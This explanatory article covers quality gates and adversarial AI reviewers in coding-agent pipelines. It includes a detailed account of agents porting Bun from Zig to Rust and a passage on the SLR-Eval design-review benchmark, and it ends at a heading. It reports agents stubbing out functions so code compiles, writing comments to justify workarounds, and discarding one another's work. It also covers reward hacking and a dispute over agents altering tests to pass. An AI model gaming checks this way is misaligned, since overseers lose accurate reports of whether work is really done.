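# Automated quality gates and adversarial AI review in software pipelines run by AI agents

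## How a pipeline of stages, checks and AI reviewers works

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Teams that rely on coding agents often split the work into stages. The agent writes a specification (what the software should do), then a plan (how to build it), then the code and its tests, and each stage uses the output of the previous one. A fixed sequence of such stages is called a pipeline. A gate is a check that the work must pass before it moves to the next stage. Teams usually build gates because agents write more code than anyone can read, as *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) argues, so more of the checking has to be automatic.

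A deterministic gate is a program that applies a fixed rule to decide whether work passes. Examples include compilers, which reject code that breaks the rules of the programming language; linters, which search the text of the code for patterns that usually indicate a problem; test suites; and speed benchmarks with a set threshold. An AI reviewer is a language model that judges a specification, a design or a code change. In an adversarial review, which is common, the model is instructed to assume that the work is wrong and to find out how. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) calls the two kinds of check "computational" and "inferential". Computational checks take milliseconds to seconds and are cheap enough to run on every change. Inferential checks are slower and more expensive, and their answers vary more from run to run.

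### One feature, from request to merge

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit that takes a coding agent through four stages called specify, plan, tasks and implement. Each stage produces a document for the next, and the developer checks it before the agent continues. The toolkit's current page, GitHub's *Spec Kit*, also lists quality checklists and an analysis that compares the documents with one another. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which an ordinary program records the stages and starts each one only after the previous one has ended. No language model takes part in that decision, so an agent cannot persuade the program to let it skip ahead. The example feature that follows is made up, but real pipelines use gates like these.

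The agent receives a one-line request to put a rate limit on the login page so that nobody can try thousands of passwords. It writes a specification that says the server must refuse further attempts on an account after five wrong passwords within fifteen minutes, until the fifteen minutes are over. A linter for specifications can confirm that every requirement is complete and has a testable condition, but it cannot detect that this rule lets a stranger lock any customer out by typing five wrong passwords for that customer's account. An adversarial AI reviewer might catch this problem. A person then approves the specification or sends it back to be rewritten. In Madatha's system, the more critical kinds of work cannot leave this stage without a record that a specification reviewer took part, though the record does not show how good the review was.

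The plan specifies where the count of wrong passwords will be stored. Suppose the agent chooses the web server's memory. The site runs on four servers, so each would keep its own count, and an attacker would get twenty guesses instead of five. There is no code for a compiler to check yet, so the gate is usually an AI reviewer, a person or both. If they object, the agent revises the plan. Once the plan passes, the agent splits it into small tasks, and a simple check confirms that every requirement has at least one task.

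Then the agent writes the code, and most of the deterministic gates apply from this point on. The compiler rejects a call to a function that does not exist, the linter flags an unused variable, and a scanner looks for secret keys left in the files. When a check fails, the agent receives the error message and tries again. A pipeline can have many such gates. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) documents a pipeline with 28 blocking gates, one of which applies 188 machine-checkable rules, and two more gates that only give warnings. The pipeline also offers an optional review by three language models from different vendors, with an arbiter model for the findings they dispute, but this review does not count as a gate.

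The test suite comes next. One test enters five wrong passwords and checks that the server refuses the sixth attempt. Another moves a simulated clock forward fifteen minutes and checks that the right password works again. A benchmark checks that a login still takes less than, say, 200 milliseconds. Madatha's system also keeps a list that links each requirement to its files and tests, but the agent has to declare those links. If the agent edits a file without declaring a link, a warning appears only afterwards.

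The last step is the merge, which adds the change to the team's shared code. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company where one quality-gate command runs the same way on a programmer's workstation and everywhere else in the pipeline. A merge also needs approval from the people responsible for the code being changed, and two AI agents review the change.

Some failures do not go away on the second try, so a pipeline needs a rule for when the agent should stop. Madatha allows three automatic repair attempts within a stage and then hands the work to a person, citing earlier work in which language models' success at debugging fell sharply within two or three attempts. Teams can change the default of three, and Madatha has not measured how much time the gates take. People also approve or reject the work at four fixed points: after the specification, after the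 design, before release and at the final merge. Rejected work returns only to the start of the stage just reviewed, and the count of repair attempts resets to zero. That rule suits sloppy code but works badly for the lockout problem if nobody notices it until the last review, because the mistake is in the specification, several stages back. GitHub more loosely advises returning to the specification whenever something does not make sense.

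### A fixed rule can still give a varying answer

A gate that applies a deterministic rule can still give different results from one run to the next. The most common cause is a flaky test, which *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines as one that passes and fails on the same version of the code. The test may depend on timing, a random value or a file that another test left behind. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a year of records from 649 projects of OpenStack, a large open-source system for cloud computing. They found 29,911 builds (automatic runs that assemble and test the code) that failed although another run on the same code succeeded. Agents may add to the problem. According to *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), 5.2% of the tests that agents wrote contained non-deterministic calls, compared with 3.1% of those that people wrote.

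The usual remedy is to rerun the failed test, but this can let real faults through. Suppose the rate limiter wrongly allows two login attempts that arrive at the same instant, because both read the old count. A test that provokes this fault might fail in half its runs. If the team allows up to three reruns and accepts any pass, the faulty code gets through about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

Benchmark results vary too. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 114 papers on the quality of code from language models, points out that running time depends on the machine and its surroundings, so a sound measurement may need repeated runs. A login that averages 195 milliseconds can pass or fail a 200-millisecond threshold depending on what else the computer is doing.

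### False passes and false alarms

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets faulty work through. A false alarm blocks sound work or reports a fault that does not exist. How much each error matters depends on how common faults are. For example, suppose 10% of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a gate catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
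|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Blocked | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the changes that pass, 2.3% are faulty, down from 10% before the gate, but 36% of the blocked changes are sound. If the agent improves until only 2% of its changes are faulty and the gate stays the same, the gate blocks 65 changes, 49 of which are sound. About three-quarters of its blocks are then false alarms, and the team will be tempted to ignore them.

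*Agentic Code Quality* recommends calling people in only when the automated guardrails break. In the first example, people would review the 125 blocked changes, 45 of which are sound, while the 20 faulty changes that passed would reach users without human review. This policy is safe only if the team can estimate how many faults get through another way, such as by reading a random sample of the changes that passed.

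The table covers only the first attempt, but in an agent pipeline the agent revises the 80 rejected faulty changes and resubmits them. Suppose it fixes half of them and resubmits the other 40 still broken. If the gate again misses one in five, 8 more faulty changes get through, raising the total from 20 to 28. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that edits until a check passes may satisfy the check without fixing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking. False alarms also do damage, because the agent will change working code to satisfy a mistaken complaint.

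Few real gates have both error rates reported. The rule-based detector in CyberSecEval, a benchmark for secure coding, is an exception. He et al. report that 96% of its warnings were correct and that it found 79% of the insecure patterns its 189 rules represent. It therefore missed about a fifth of the patterns its rules cover, and the 79% figure does not account for any other kind of fault.

### Why stacked gates help less than they seem to

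Multiplying reviewers' miss rates gives the share of faults they all miss only if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. In that case, two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults would together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and a third with the same miss rate would bring that down to 2.7%.

Suppose instead that 20% of all faults are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the remaining 80%. Each on its own still misses 30%, because 20% plus 12.5% of 80% is 30%. Together, two of them miss

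20% + 80% × 0.125 × 0.125 = 21.25%.

A third reviewer brings the combined miss rate to about 20.2%, and adding more reviewers never gets it below 20%. Mistakes that several reviewers share are called correlated errors. A team can't find them by measuring each reviewer separately, because each one misses 30% of faults whether or not the mistakes are shared. The team has to give every reviewer the same faulty changes and count the faults that all of them miss.

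Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for the same missile-defence problem, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be included. The 27 programs were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 of them, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake, such as forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0.

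*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found more shared failures than expected, 429 rather than 115. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Correlated failures therefore reduce the benefit of a second opinion but don't necessarily eliminate it. The remaining benefit depends on how many errors the reviewers share, and AI judges can share many. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges on a language task were worth about two independent ones.

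Checking code against new information, such as a specification, reduces the blind spot more reliably than adding another reviewer of the same code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer with no specification can compare the code only with itself. One of his planted bugs broke a medical coding rule that codes for the external cause of an injury may never be the main diagnosis. Four AI reviewers read the function five times each, and none of them noticed the bug. A test scenario that stated the rule caught it at once. As Zietsman says, the scenario had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote it knew where the bug was. Still, the example shows how a fault can be invisible to a reviewer who sees only the code, which was tidy and consistent but didn't contain the rule it broke. Using a different model for the second review may also help. *When Does a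 Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that one review by the same model plus one by a different model covered 56.7% of planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the same model, though the comparison was made after the fact and the result depended on which runs were paired.

False alarms add up. Two independent gates that each block 5% of sound work will together block almost 10%. If 28 independent gates each wrongly block one sound change in 200, together they will block 13% of sound changes. Adding gates can therefore block enough sound work to be a nuisance well before it makes the pipeline safe.

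### Fixed rules first, model judgment for the rest

Designers are commonly advised to use fixed rules wherever possible and keep AI reviewers for what rules cannot express. He et al. describe such a sequence. Deterministic checks first screen for known syntax, dependency and security problems. Code that runs then goes through the project's tests, stress inputs and, where speed matters, time and memory measurements. A model judges the remaining cases that have written criteria, and people handle the unresolved or high-stakes ones. Zietsman would add an executable specification, which a program can test the code against, before all of these stages.

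Much of the reason to use this order is cost. If the work must pass every gate and nobody edits it in between, the order doesn't affect what gets through. It only avoids paying for an AI review of code that does not compile. Once agents repair the work between gates, rerunning the gates matters more than their order. A fix that satisfies the AI reviewer may break the rate limiter's tests, so He and colleagues advise limiting retries and rerunning the whole gate after each repair.

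Madatha goes further and holds that one non-deterministic component cannot be a trustworthy control for another, which seems too strong. The people who approve work at the four fixed points in his own pipeline are not deterministic either, and a reviewer whose answers vary still reduces false passes if it finds some faults that the rules miss. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* gives a better reason for caution, which is that neither kind of check reliably catches a wrong diagnosis of the original issue, unneeded features or misunderstood instructions. If the request was unclear, the rate limiter can pass every gate and still not be what the person wanted.

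The evidence for the layered sequence is also piecemeal. He and colleagues say they assembled the sequence from controls that other researchers had evaluated separately, and none of the 114 papers they reviewed tested all of it together as a working production system.

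## Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, coding agents translated Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript outside the web browser, and developers also use it to install packages, bundle code and run tests. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. All of them ran Anthropic's model Claude, at a total cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and he used a prerelease version of Claude, so both he and his employer had an interest in the port looking good. However, Bun's code and its history are public, and outsiders have checked parts of his account.

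Bun was ported because of memory bugs. Zig programmers have to release memory explicitly. Using memory after releasing it is a use-after-free bug, releasing it twice is a double-free, and never releasing it is a leak. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and Sumner traces many of Bun's crashes and leaks to code that combines the two approaches. Neither he nor Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, blames Zig for them. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) writes that the quality of Bun's code increasingly horrified the Zig team.

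The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. It releases the value when the owner goes out of scope and rejects code that would use the value afterwards. Programmers can bypass these protections with the `unsafe` keyword, which Bun must use wherever it calls its bundled C and C++ libraries.

Sumner decided to port the Zig code to Rust as literally as possible and leave improvements for later. A literal port is easier to check because each Rust file can be compared with its Zig original. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. The working Zig program served as an exact specification for the port, which few pipelines have when they start.

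### The guide, the trial and the first draft

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. One rule forbids agents from using raw pointers (memory addresses that Rust does not check) just to silence the compiler.

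The agents also needed to know how long each piece of memory should stay valid and what should release it. Zig code often doesn't state this, so one set of agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for it. Two adversarial reviewers checked each proposal before it went into a table. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), which used an AI-assisted analysis of the port's history, reports that the table had 2,253 rows, each citing its evidence. In another round of review, adversarial reviewers looked for conflicts between the guide and the table, and Sumner read the material himself. A mistake at this stage would have spread to every file that relied on it.

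A trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files came next. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers checked it against the original, the guide and the table, and another agent applied their corrections.

When Sumner started the same process on all the files, the agents began undoing one another's work within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and one of them ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including the other agents'. Another agent restored stashed changes, and then an agent ran a hard reset, which discards uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions so that agents could only commit specific files and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. He then spread the work over four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

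At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers examined every line before an agent committed it, but none of the code worked yet. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commits, reports a median gap of nine seconds between commits over the whole port, while compiling Rust takes minutes. Judging by the time zones recorded in the commits, 6,667 came from the automated system and 88 from Sumner's computer. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code.

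### One writer, two reviewers, one fixer

Nearly every stage of the port used the same loop. An implementer agent made a change, at least two adversarial reviewers examined it, and a fixer applied their corrections. Each reviewer had a separate context window (the text a model can draw on when it responds). Sumner kept writing and reviewing code separate because he finds that a model that has just written code is biased towards getting it accepted.

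The code reviewers see the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) but none of the implementer's reasoning. In the file-by-file translation, they also compared the result with the Zig original. That comparison probably helped a lot. In Zietsman's experiment, reviewers who had only the code missed a violation of a rule that the code itself did not state.

One of the bugs the reviewers caught shows what they could add to the compiler. On Windows, Bun uses a C library called libuv to handle input and output. When Bun no longer needed a pipe to another program, the new Rust code closed it like this:

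```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

The code compiled, and it looks reasonable. When it runs, the following happens:

1. The code asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv does not do so at once. It keeps the pipe's memory address and finishes the job on the next turn of its loop.
2. The block ends at the closing brace. The variable `pipe` owned the memory, so Rust releases it.
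3. On the next turn, libuv uses the address of memory that Rust has already released, which is a use-after-free. It then calls `on_pipe_close`, which releases the same memory again.

The compiler accepted the code because Rust's ownership rules do not cover an address that a C library has kept. Zig does not free memory automatically, so a line like this could be correct in Zig but wrong when copied into Rust. The reviewer noticed the mismatch. The fix was to call `Box::leak(pipe)` first, which stops Rust from freeing the memory and leaves that to `on_pipe_close`. A test might well have missed the bug, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a moment and the program can keep running normally.

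Sumner presents this as one of three examples out of many. He gives no total, and no count of the reviewers' false alarms.

### Sixteen thousand errors as a to-do list

The Zig code had compiled as a single unit, in which any file could refer to any other. Sumner wanted the Rust code split into about 100 packages, called crates, so that it would compile faster, but Rust does not allow circular dependencies between crates. After the agents removed the circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

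A script saved the compiler errors to a file and grouped them by crate, and the workflow divided them among 64 agents in 16 loops. In each loop, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections. The compiler ran only at the start of each round so the agents would not interfere with each other. Gergely estimated that this took about half a day, most of it while Sumner's team slept.

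At first, agents told to get all the crates to compile stubbed out the functions that had errors, replacing their contents with placeholders that compiled but did nothing useful. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner had the reviewers enforce a new rule that if a workaround needs a paragraph-long comment to defend it, the code is wrong and the agent must fix it. He reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

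The rule worked because the agents had explained their stubs in comments. It would have missed a stub without a comment, unless a reviewer noticed the empty function or a test called it.

Once the crates compiled, the agents ran smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program runs at all. They started with `bun --version`, which only prints the version number. At first the pieces of the program did not link, and when they did, Bun crashed on startup. The agents worked through Bun's commands one by one, using each crash report as the next task, until `bun test` could run a test file.

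### Passing the tests on six platforms

The agents then ran the test suite in batches of about 100 files and fixed whatever failed, with two reviewers on each fix. Some tests use up every network connection on a machine or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner had to limit the memory and processor time each one could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The last gate was continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program and runs its tests automatically after a change. Bun's CI covers Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. On the first run, tests failed in 972 files. Two days later the number was 23, and Linux passed completely a day and a half after that. Sumner gives the size of the final suite for three of the six platforms:

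| Platform | Test files | Tests | Individual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13, x64) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 (arm64) | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 (x64) | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after one build passed on all six platforms and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. Some earlier builds had also passed on every platform, but the four test builds just before the last one had failures on all of them. The code was still changing between builds, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the tests were flaky. But flakiness was a problem during the port, and *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* lists three rounds of work by agents to stabilise unreliable tests.

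The pipeline also treated speed as a quality gate. The same analysis describes a set of agents that started whenever CI flagged a slower benchmark, and their fixes went into the port 19 times. *I've Given Up on Bun*, by Hulk in Public, quotes the merge request, which described the benchmarks as between neutral and faster. By July, Sumner had measured five web servers handling 2.8% to 4.8% more requests per second than on the last Zig version, and three build jobs running 2.2% to 4.7% faster. Those tests compared two releases of Bun on one type of Linux machine, and the newer release also contained other improvements, so the gain can't all be attributed to Rust.

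The record doesn't separate the tests' contribution from the reviewers', because Sumner ran the port once, with both. The 972 failing files, almost a quarter of the total, show that the reviewers missed a lot, but many files may have failed for the same few reasons. The reviewers also examined the later repairs and may have rejected some that would have passed a test without fixing the fault. They clearly caught the use-after-free, but nobody knows whether a test would have found it later. A fair comparison would require porting the same files with and without reviewers, then counting the faults left in each version.

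### The dispute over the tests

The test suite was the main evidence that the port worked, so it mattered whether the agents had changed it. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. On the programming forum Hacker News, xiphias2 said after looking through the commits that the port was making failing tests pass by changing them. Sumner called that false. He wrote that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that most of the added lines were new tests. He also wrote that no existing test had lost any checks, and that the only skipped tests were five new ones for known bugs the old suite had not covered.

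He also explained a change to the tests that could look suspicious. Some tests give a parser, the part of Bun that reads structured text, a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expect an error message rather than a crash. The Rust parser used less memory per level and could read the whole file, so the tests failed because there was no error. The team raised the depth to 200,000 levels, and the tests still check the same behavior.

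The most specific charge was that someone had added a pause to a test of reading another program's output just to make the test pass. According to nlsmdn, in *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars*, a user called skyfallwastaken made this charge in a comment on the merge request, #30412. A pause can hide a timing fault. However, readers in xiphias2's thread pointed out that the commit was labelled a revert, which suggests that the pause had been there before the port. The test also needs some delay because, going by its name, it reads the output "after a few milliseconds". On the evidence quoted, the agents seem to have restored an old test.

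A better reason for concern is michaellady's finding that several commits in the last 48 hours before the merge altered tests. One reverted test changes other than additions, and another re-enabled some tests. michaellady concludes that the test suite kept changing during the port. The commits also suggest that someone was cleaning up the suite before the merge, which fits Sumner's account of the final result. Still, agents could evidently edit the tests as they worked. Making the test files read-only, or running the original tests separately at the end, would have left much less room for dispute.

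### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and broke because of it. All 19 had been fixed by then. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. He doesn't say why the gates missed each one, but in two cases the reason is fairly clear from the code.

One involved an assertion, a line that states what should be true at some point in a program. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates whatever is inside the brackets every time. The agents translated it as `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds, the fast versions that users install, along with everything inside the brackets. Usually this does no harm, because the brackets contain only a comparison. In this case they also contained a call that did some work. Simplified, the line was:

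```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to the records that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page while the programmer edits its code. Release builds omitted the call, so the file was never added and hot reloading broke in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

The fault did not appear in debug builds, the slower versions that programmers use while developing. The agents ran at least some of their local tests on these builds, so those tests could not have caught it. A test on a release build would have needed the right kind of React project and the right sequence of edits to reveal it. The reviewers were checking whether the Rust matched the Zig, and these two lines matched almost word for word. A linter that flags data-changing calls inside `debug_assert!` would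 probably have been a better gate for this mistake than a third reviewer.

The other regression began with a number that an agent had filled in provisionally. Bun stores long file names in a shared list, and when the main part is full, further names go into overflow blocks. In the Zig version a block held 2,048 names. The agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment describing it as a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real value, and no later phase did. The limits that Sumner reports fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable overflow blocks:

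Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. This also exposed a mistake the agents had copied from the Zig code, which made the program try to use one slot past the end of the list. Rust checks for this and stopped the program. The Zig version ran without such checks on Linux and macOS, so it would have overwritten other memory, although only a project with more than eight million long file names could have reached that point.

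Only a test with over 270,000 long file names would have shown the difference. The reviewers who first saw the 64 could read in the comment that it was temporary, and may have thought it acceptable for that reason. Reviewers who saw only diffs would not have seen it again unless somebody edited the line. The agents had a standard marker for unfinished work, and michaellady found none left in the merged code. But this placeholder was an ordinary constant with a comment, so a search for the markers would have missed it.

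Two other regressions were simpler. In one, Bun crashed when it read certain text with an odd number of bytes, because the old code ignored the leftover byte and its Rust replacement did not allow one. In the other, an update command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". The implementer and reviewers were all Claude, so they may share a tendency to overlook differences like these. Nobody tested this by giving the 19 faults to a different model.

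### Memory faults that the tests did not show

Some faults that the agents found before the merge were much harder to see. When a Rust function has exclusive access to a piece of data, the compiler assumes that nothing else will change it, so the function may read a value once and keep using its copy. In Bun, such a function can call JavaScript code, which can call back into Bun and change the value, leaving the function with an outdated copy. In one case, a loop that waited for a condition to become true checked it only once, so the loop never ended if the condition was false at that moment.

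According to their own report, which michaellady recovered, the agents looked for such places by searching for suspicious patterns. The search produced 277 candidates, which two adversarial reviewers reduced to 73. The agents then read the machine code that the compiler had produced and found that it reused outdated values in 23 places. In 46 others the code broke Rust's rules but happened to work, and four, which the agents classed as Windows-only, stayed undecided.

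michaellady infers that the tests offered little protection against this kind of fault, since it took machine code to confirm the 23 cases. A later check of the merged code found 22 of them fixed and one missed. The agents had also changed the program that generates much of Bun's code so that it would create fewer such functions. Just before the merge, the team deleted the audit reports from the code, which made all of this harder for outsiders to follow.

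Soon after the merge, a user called AwesomeQubic also reported in GitHub issue #30719 that the new code failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports memory errors. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the issue's example, which creates a `PathString` (Bun's own type for file paths) from some text, frees the text and then calls a function to get the path. The function returns a reference to the freed memory. Rust programmers call such a function unsound, because callers can cause a memory error without writing `unsafe` themselves. nlsmdn quotes AwesomeQubic calling Bun "one of the most unsound codebases I have ever seen".

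The example proves that the function is unsound, but not that Bun ever uses it in that order. Tests written in TypeScript can reach internal Rust functions only through Bun's public features, so the test suite can pass even though the function is unsound. The complaint still points to a missing gate, since Miri already existed and the team could have run it on parts of the code before merging. Three days after the merge, *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) recorded a new command that runs Miri on selected crates and a fix for another serious memory fault. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) reports, with some exasperation, that Bun's bot also wrote a fix for the `PathString` issue and Claude reviewed it.

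The critics also objected to how much `unsafe` code the port contains. nlsmdn counted about twice as many unsafe blocks per line as in Deno, a competing JavaScript runtime written in Rust. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks on 21 May and judged that most could be removed. According to Sumner, by July about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. Translating the Zig code literally made the port easy to compare with the original, but it also carried over Zig's way of managing memory, which the Rust compiler is less able to check.

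No human formally approved the merge request, as michaellady notes. Sumner says he read much of the code next to the Zig original and checked that the adversarial reviewers were catching differences. He could not have read a million lines in 11 days, so his confidence depended largely on the tests and on the reviewers whose work he had sampled.

### What later reviews and fuzzing found

Security reviews continued after the merge, and within two days one had reported 36 weaknesses that an attacker might be able to reach, in areas such as the package manager and the database drivers. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes, michaellady reports. One introduced a new use-after-free, another stored a reference that might not remain valid, and the third added code that never ran and left the vulnerability unfixed.

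Sumner merged the sixth round on 27 May (*Hardening*, 2026). It tightened checks in 27 parts of Bun and added regression tests. By July there had been 11 rounds. A faithful translation also copies existing security holes, so the number of findings is not a count of the port's mistakes.

The team also set up fuzzing for Bun's parsers, which tests them on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. When the fuzzer finds a bug, it sends the case to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. According to Sumner, by July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times and had led to around 15 proposed fixes. That is a low yield for so many runs, but the fuzzing covers only the parsers, and the hot-reload fault and the file-name limit were in other parts of Bun.

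### From merge to stable release

The port reached many users before it had a stable release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that barely anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Prisma, an outside company, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the Zig version on its hosting service. It tested the Rust version under the same problems and found that the new version handled them.

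The stable release took longer than the port had. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* documents that Sumner announced it for 7 July and then postponed it several times. Meanwhile, the number of open change requests from Bun's bot rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). Some of these may be duplicates or of little value, but the queue suggests that writing code had become much faster than deciding what to accept. Lockwood also points out that the $165,000 seems to leave out the cost of the machines that ran all the tests.

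Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports fixes for over 2,900 issues, up to 35% less memory use and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the runtime that Bun aims to replace. These figures cover everything since version 1.3, including work from before the port. Version 1.4.3 followed on 10 October and fixed another 166 issues, according to *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). It is hard to tell how much more stable the change of language has made Bun without knowing how many of those 166 issues came from the port and how often each version crashes in ordinary use.

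## How well AI reviewers find flaws in a design

Bun's agents could compare their Rust code with a working Zig program. A design for something new has no such original and no code to test yet, so people and AI reviewers have to find its flaws. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how many design flaws coding agents find by comparing their criticisms of real design proposals with those of the engineers who run the projects.

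### Real proposals with the experts' answers removed

Large open-source projects often debate a major change before anyone builds it. A contributor posts a proposal, often called a request for comments, and revises it as the project's maintainers criticise it in public. The benchmark uses 58 proposals that maintainers eventually accepted. Ten come from TVM, a compiler for machine-learning models. Eight come from each of the Linux kernel, Kubernetes (which runs programs across many computers), the languages Rust and Python, React, and vLLM (which runs language models for many users at once). The average discussion had 94 comments from 15 reviewers, who had worked on their projects for a mean of 4.3 years.

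Three language models read each first draft and its discussion, and listed the flaws the experts had raised and the changes they had agreed on. One of the three also merged and refined the lists. Two researchers then checked every item against the discussion and changed or removed 24%. The final list has 1,726 criteria, with 904 describing flaws and 822 describing fixes.

The agent under test works offline. It sees the first draft, the project's code and any past proposals the project keeps, all as they stood when the author submitted the draft. For every project except Linux, it can also search earlier discussions. Its instructions are to list every flaw it can support with evidence and to propose a specific change for each. This is close to an adversarial review, because it starts from the assumption that the proposal has flaws. The agent has no limit on time or the number of findings.

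The proposals date from 2014 to 2025 and their discussions are public, so the models' training data may include some of them. That would make the scores too high, if anything.

### Three flaws in a Kubernetes proposal

One proposal from September 2025 concerns jobs, such as AI training, that make progress only when all their parts run at once. Kubernetes calls these parts pods, and its scheduler normally places each one separately. Suppose a cluster has four GPUs. Groups A and B each have four pods, and each pod needs one GPU.

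| Step | GPUs held by A | GPUs held by B | Free GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Scheduler places two pods from A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scheduler places two pods from B | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each group now waits for the two GPUs that the other holds, so neither can start. Gang scheduling avoids this deadlock by placing a whole group at once or not at all. Group A would get all four GPUs, and B would wait without holding any.

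The proposal would add gang scheduling to Kubernetes, and one of its stated goals was to prevent deadlock between two jobs of equal priority. But the scheduler would still place pods one at a time and hold each pod's GPU until the rest of the group had a place, so the sequence in the table could still happen. A timeout would eventually make both groups release their GPUs, but they could then collide again in the same way. The reviewers accepted this mechanism for the first, experimental release. For the next release, they required the scheduler to find places for the whole group together, and to start again if any pod's place didn't work.

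Another flaw was that the proposal didn't say whether one group of pods in an application could start when there was no room for another. If the first group needs the second, starting it alone wastes its GPUs, but if the groups are unrelated, making it wait wastes time. The reviewers decided that groups are independent and that pods that need each other must be in the same group.

The design also let each application set its own timeout, so an application with a very long timeout could hold scarce GPUs and block other jobs. In Kubernetes, administrators control how a cluster shares its resources, so the reviewers removed the setting from applications and left any timeout to the scheduler's own configuration.

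Code could follow the draft exactly on all three points and pass tests based on them. Within a year, contributors had merged at least 23 changes, totaling about 32,800 lines, to build or refine gang scheduling, so a flaw in the draft could have affected a lot of code.

Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, the best agent overall, submitted 32 findings on this proposal. It identified the deadlock and pointed out that the groups could collide again after the timeout, but it deferred whole-group placement to an unspecified later release without giving the experts' design for it. Like the experts, it proposed removing the timeout setting, but its reason was different: the draft did not define when the timeout started or what happened when it expired. It missed the danger that one application could starve the others, and it did not address what should happen when only one of an application's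 groups can be placed.

### How the benchmark scores an agent

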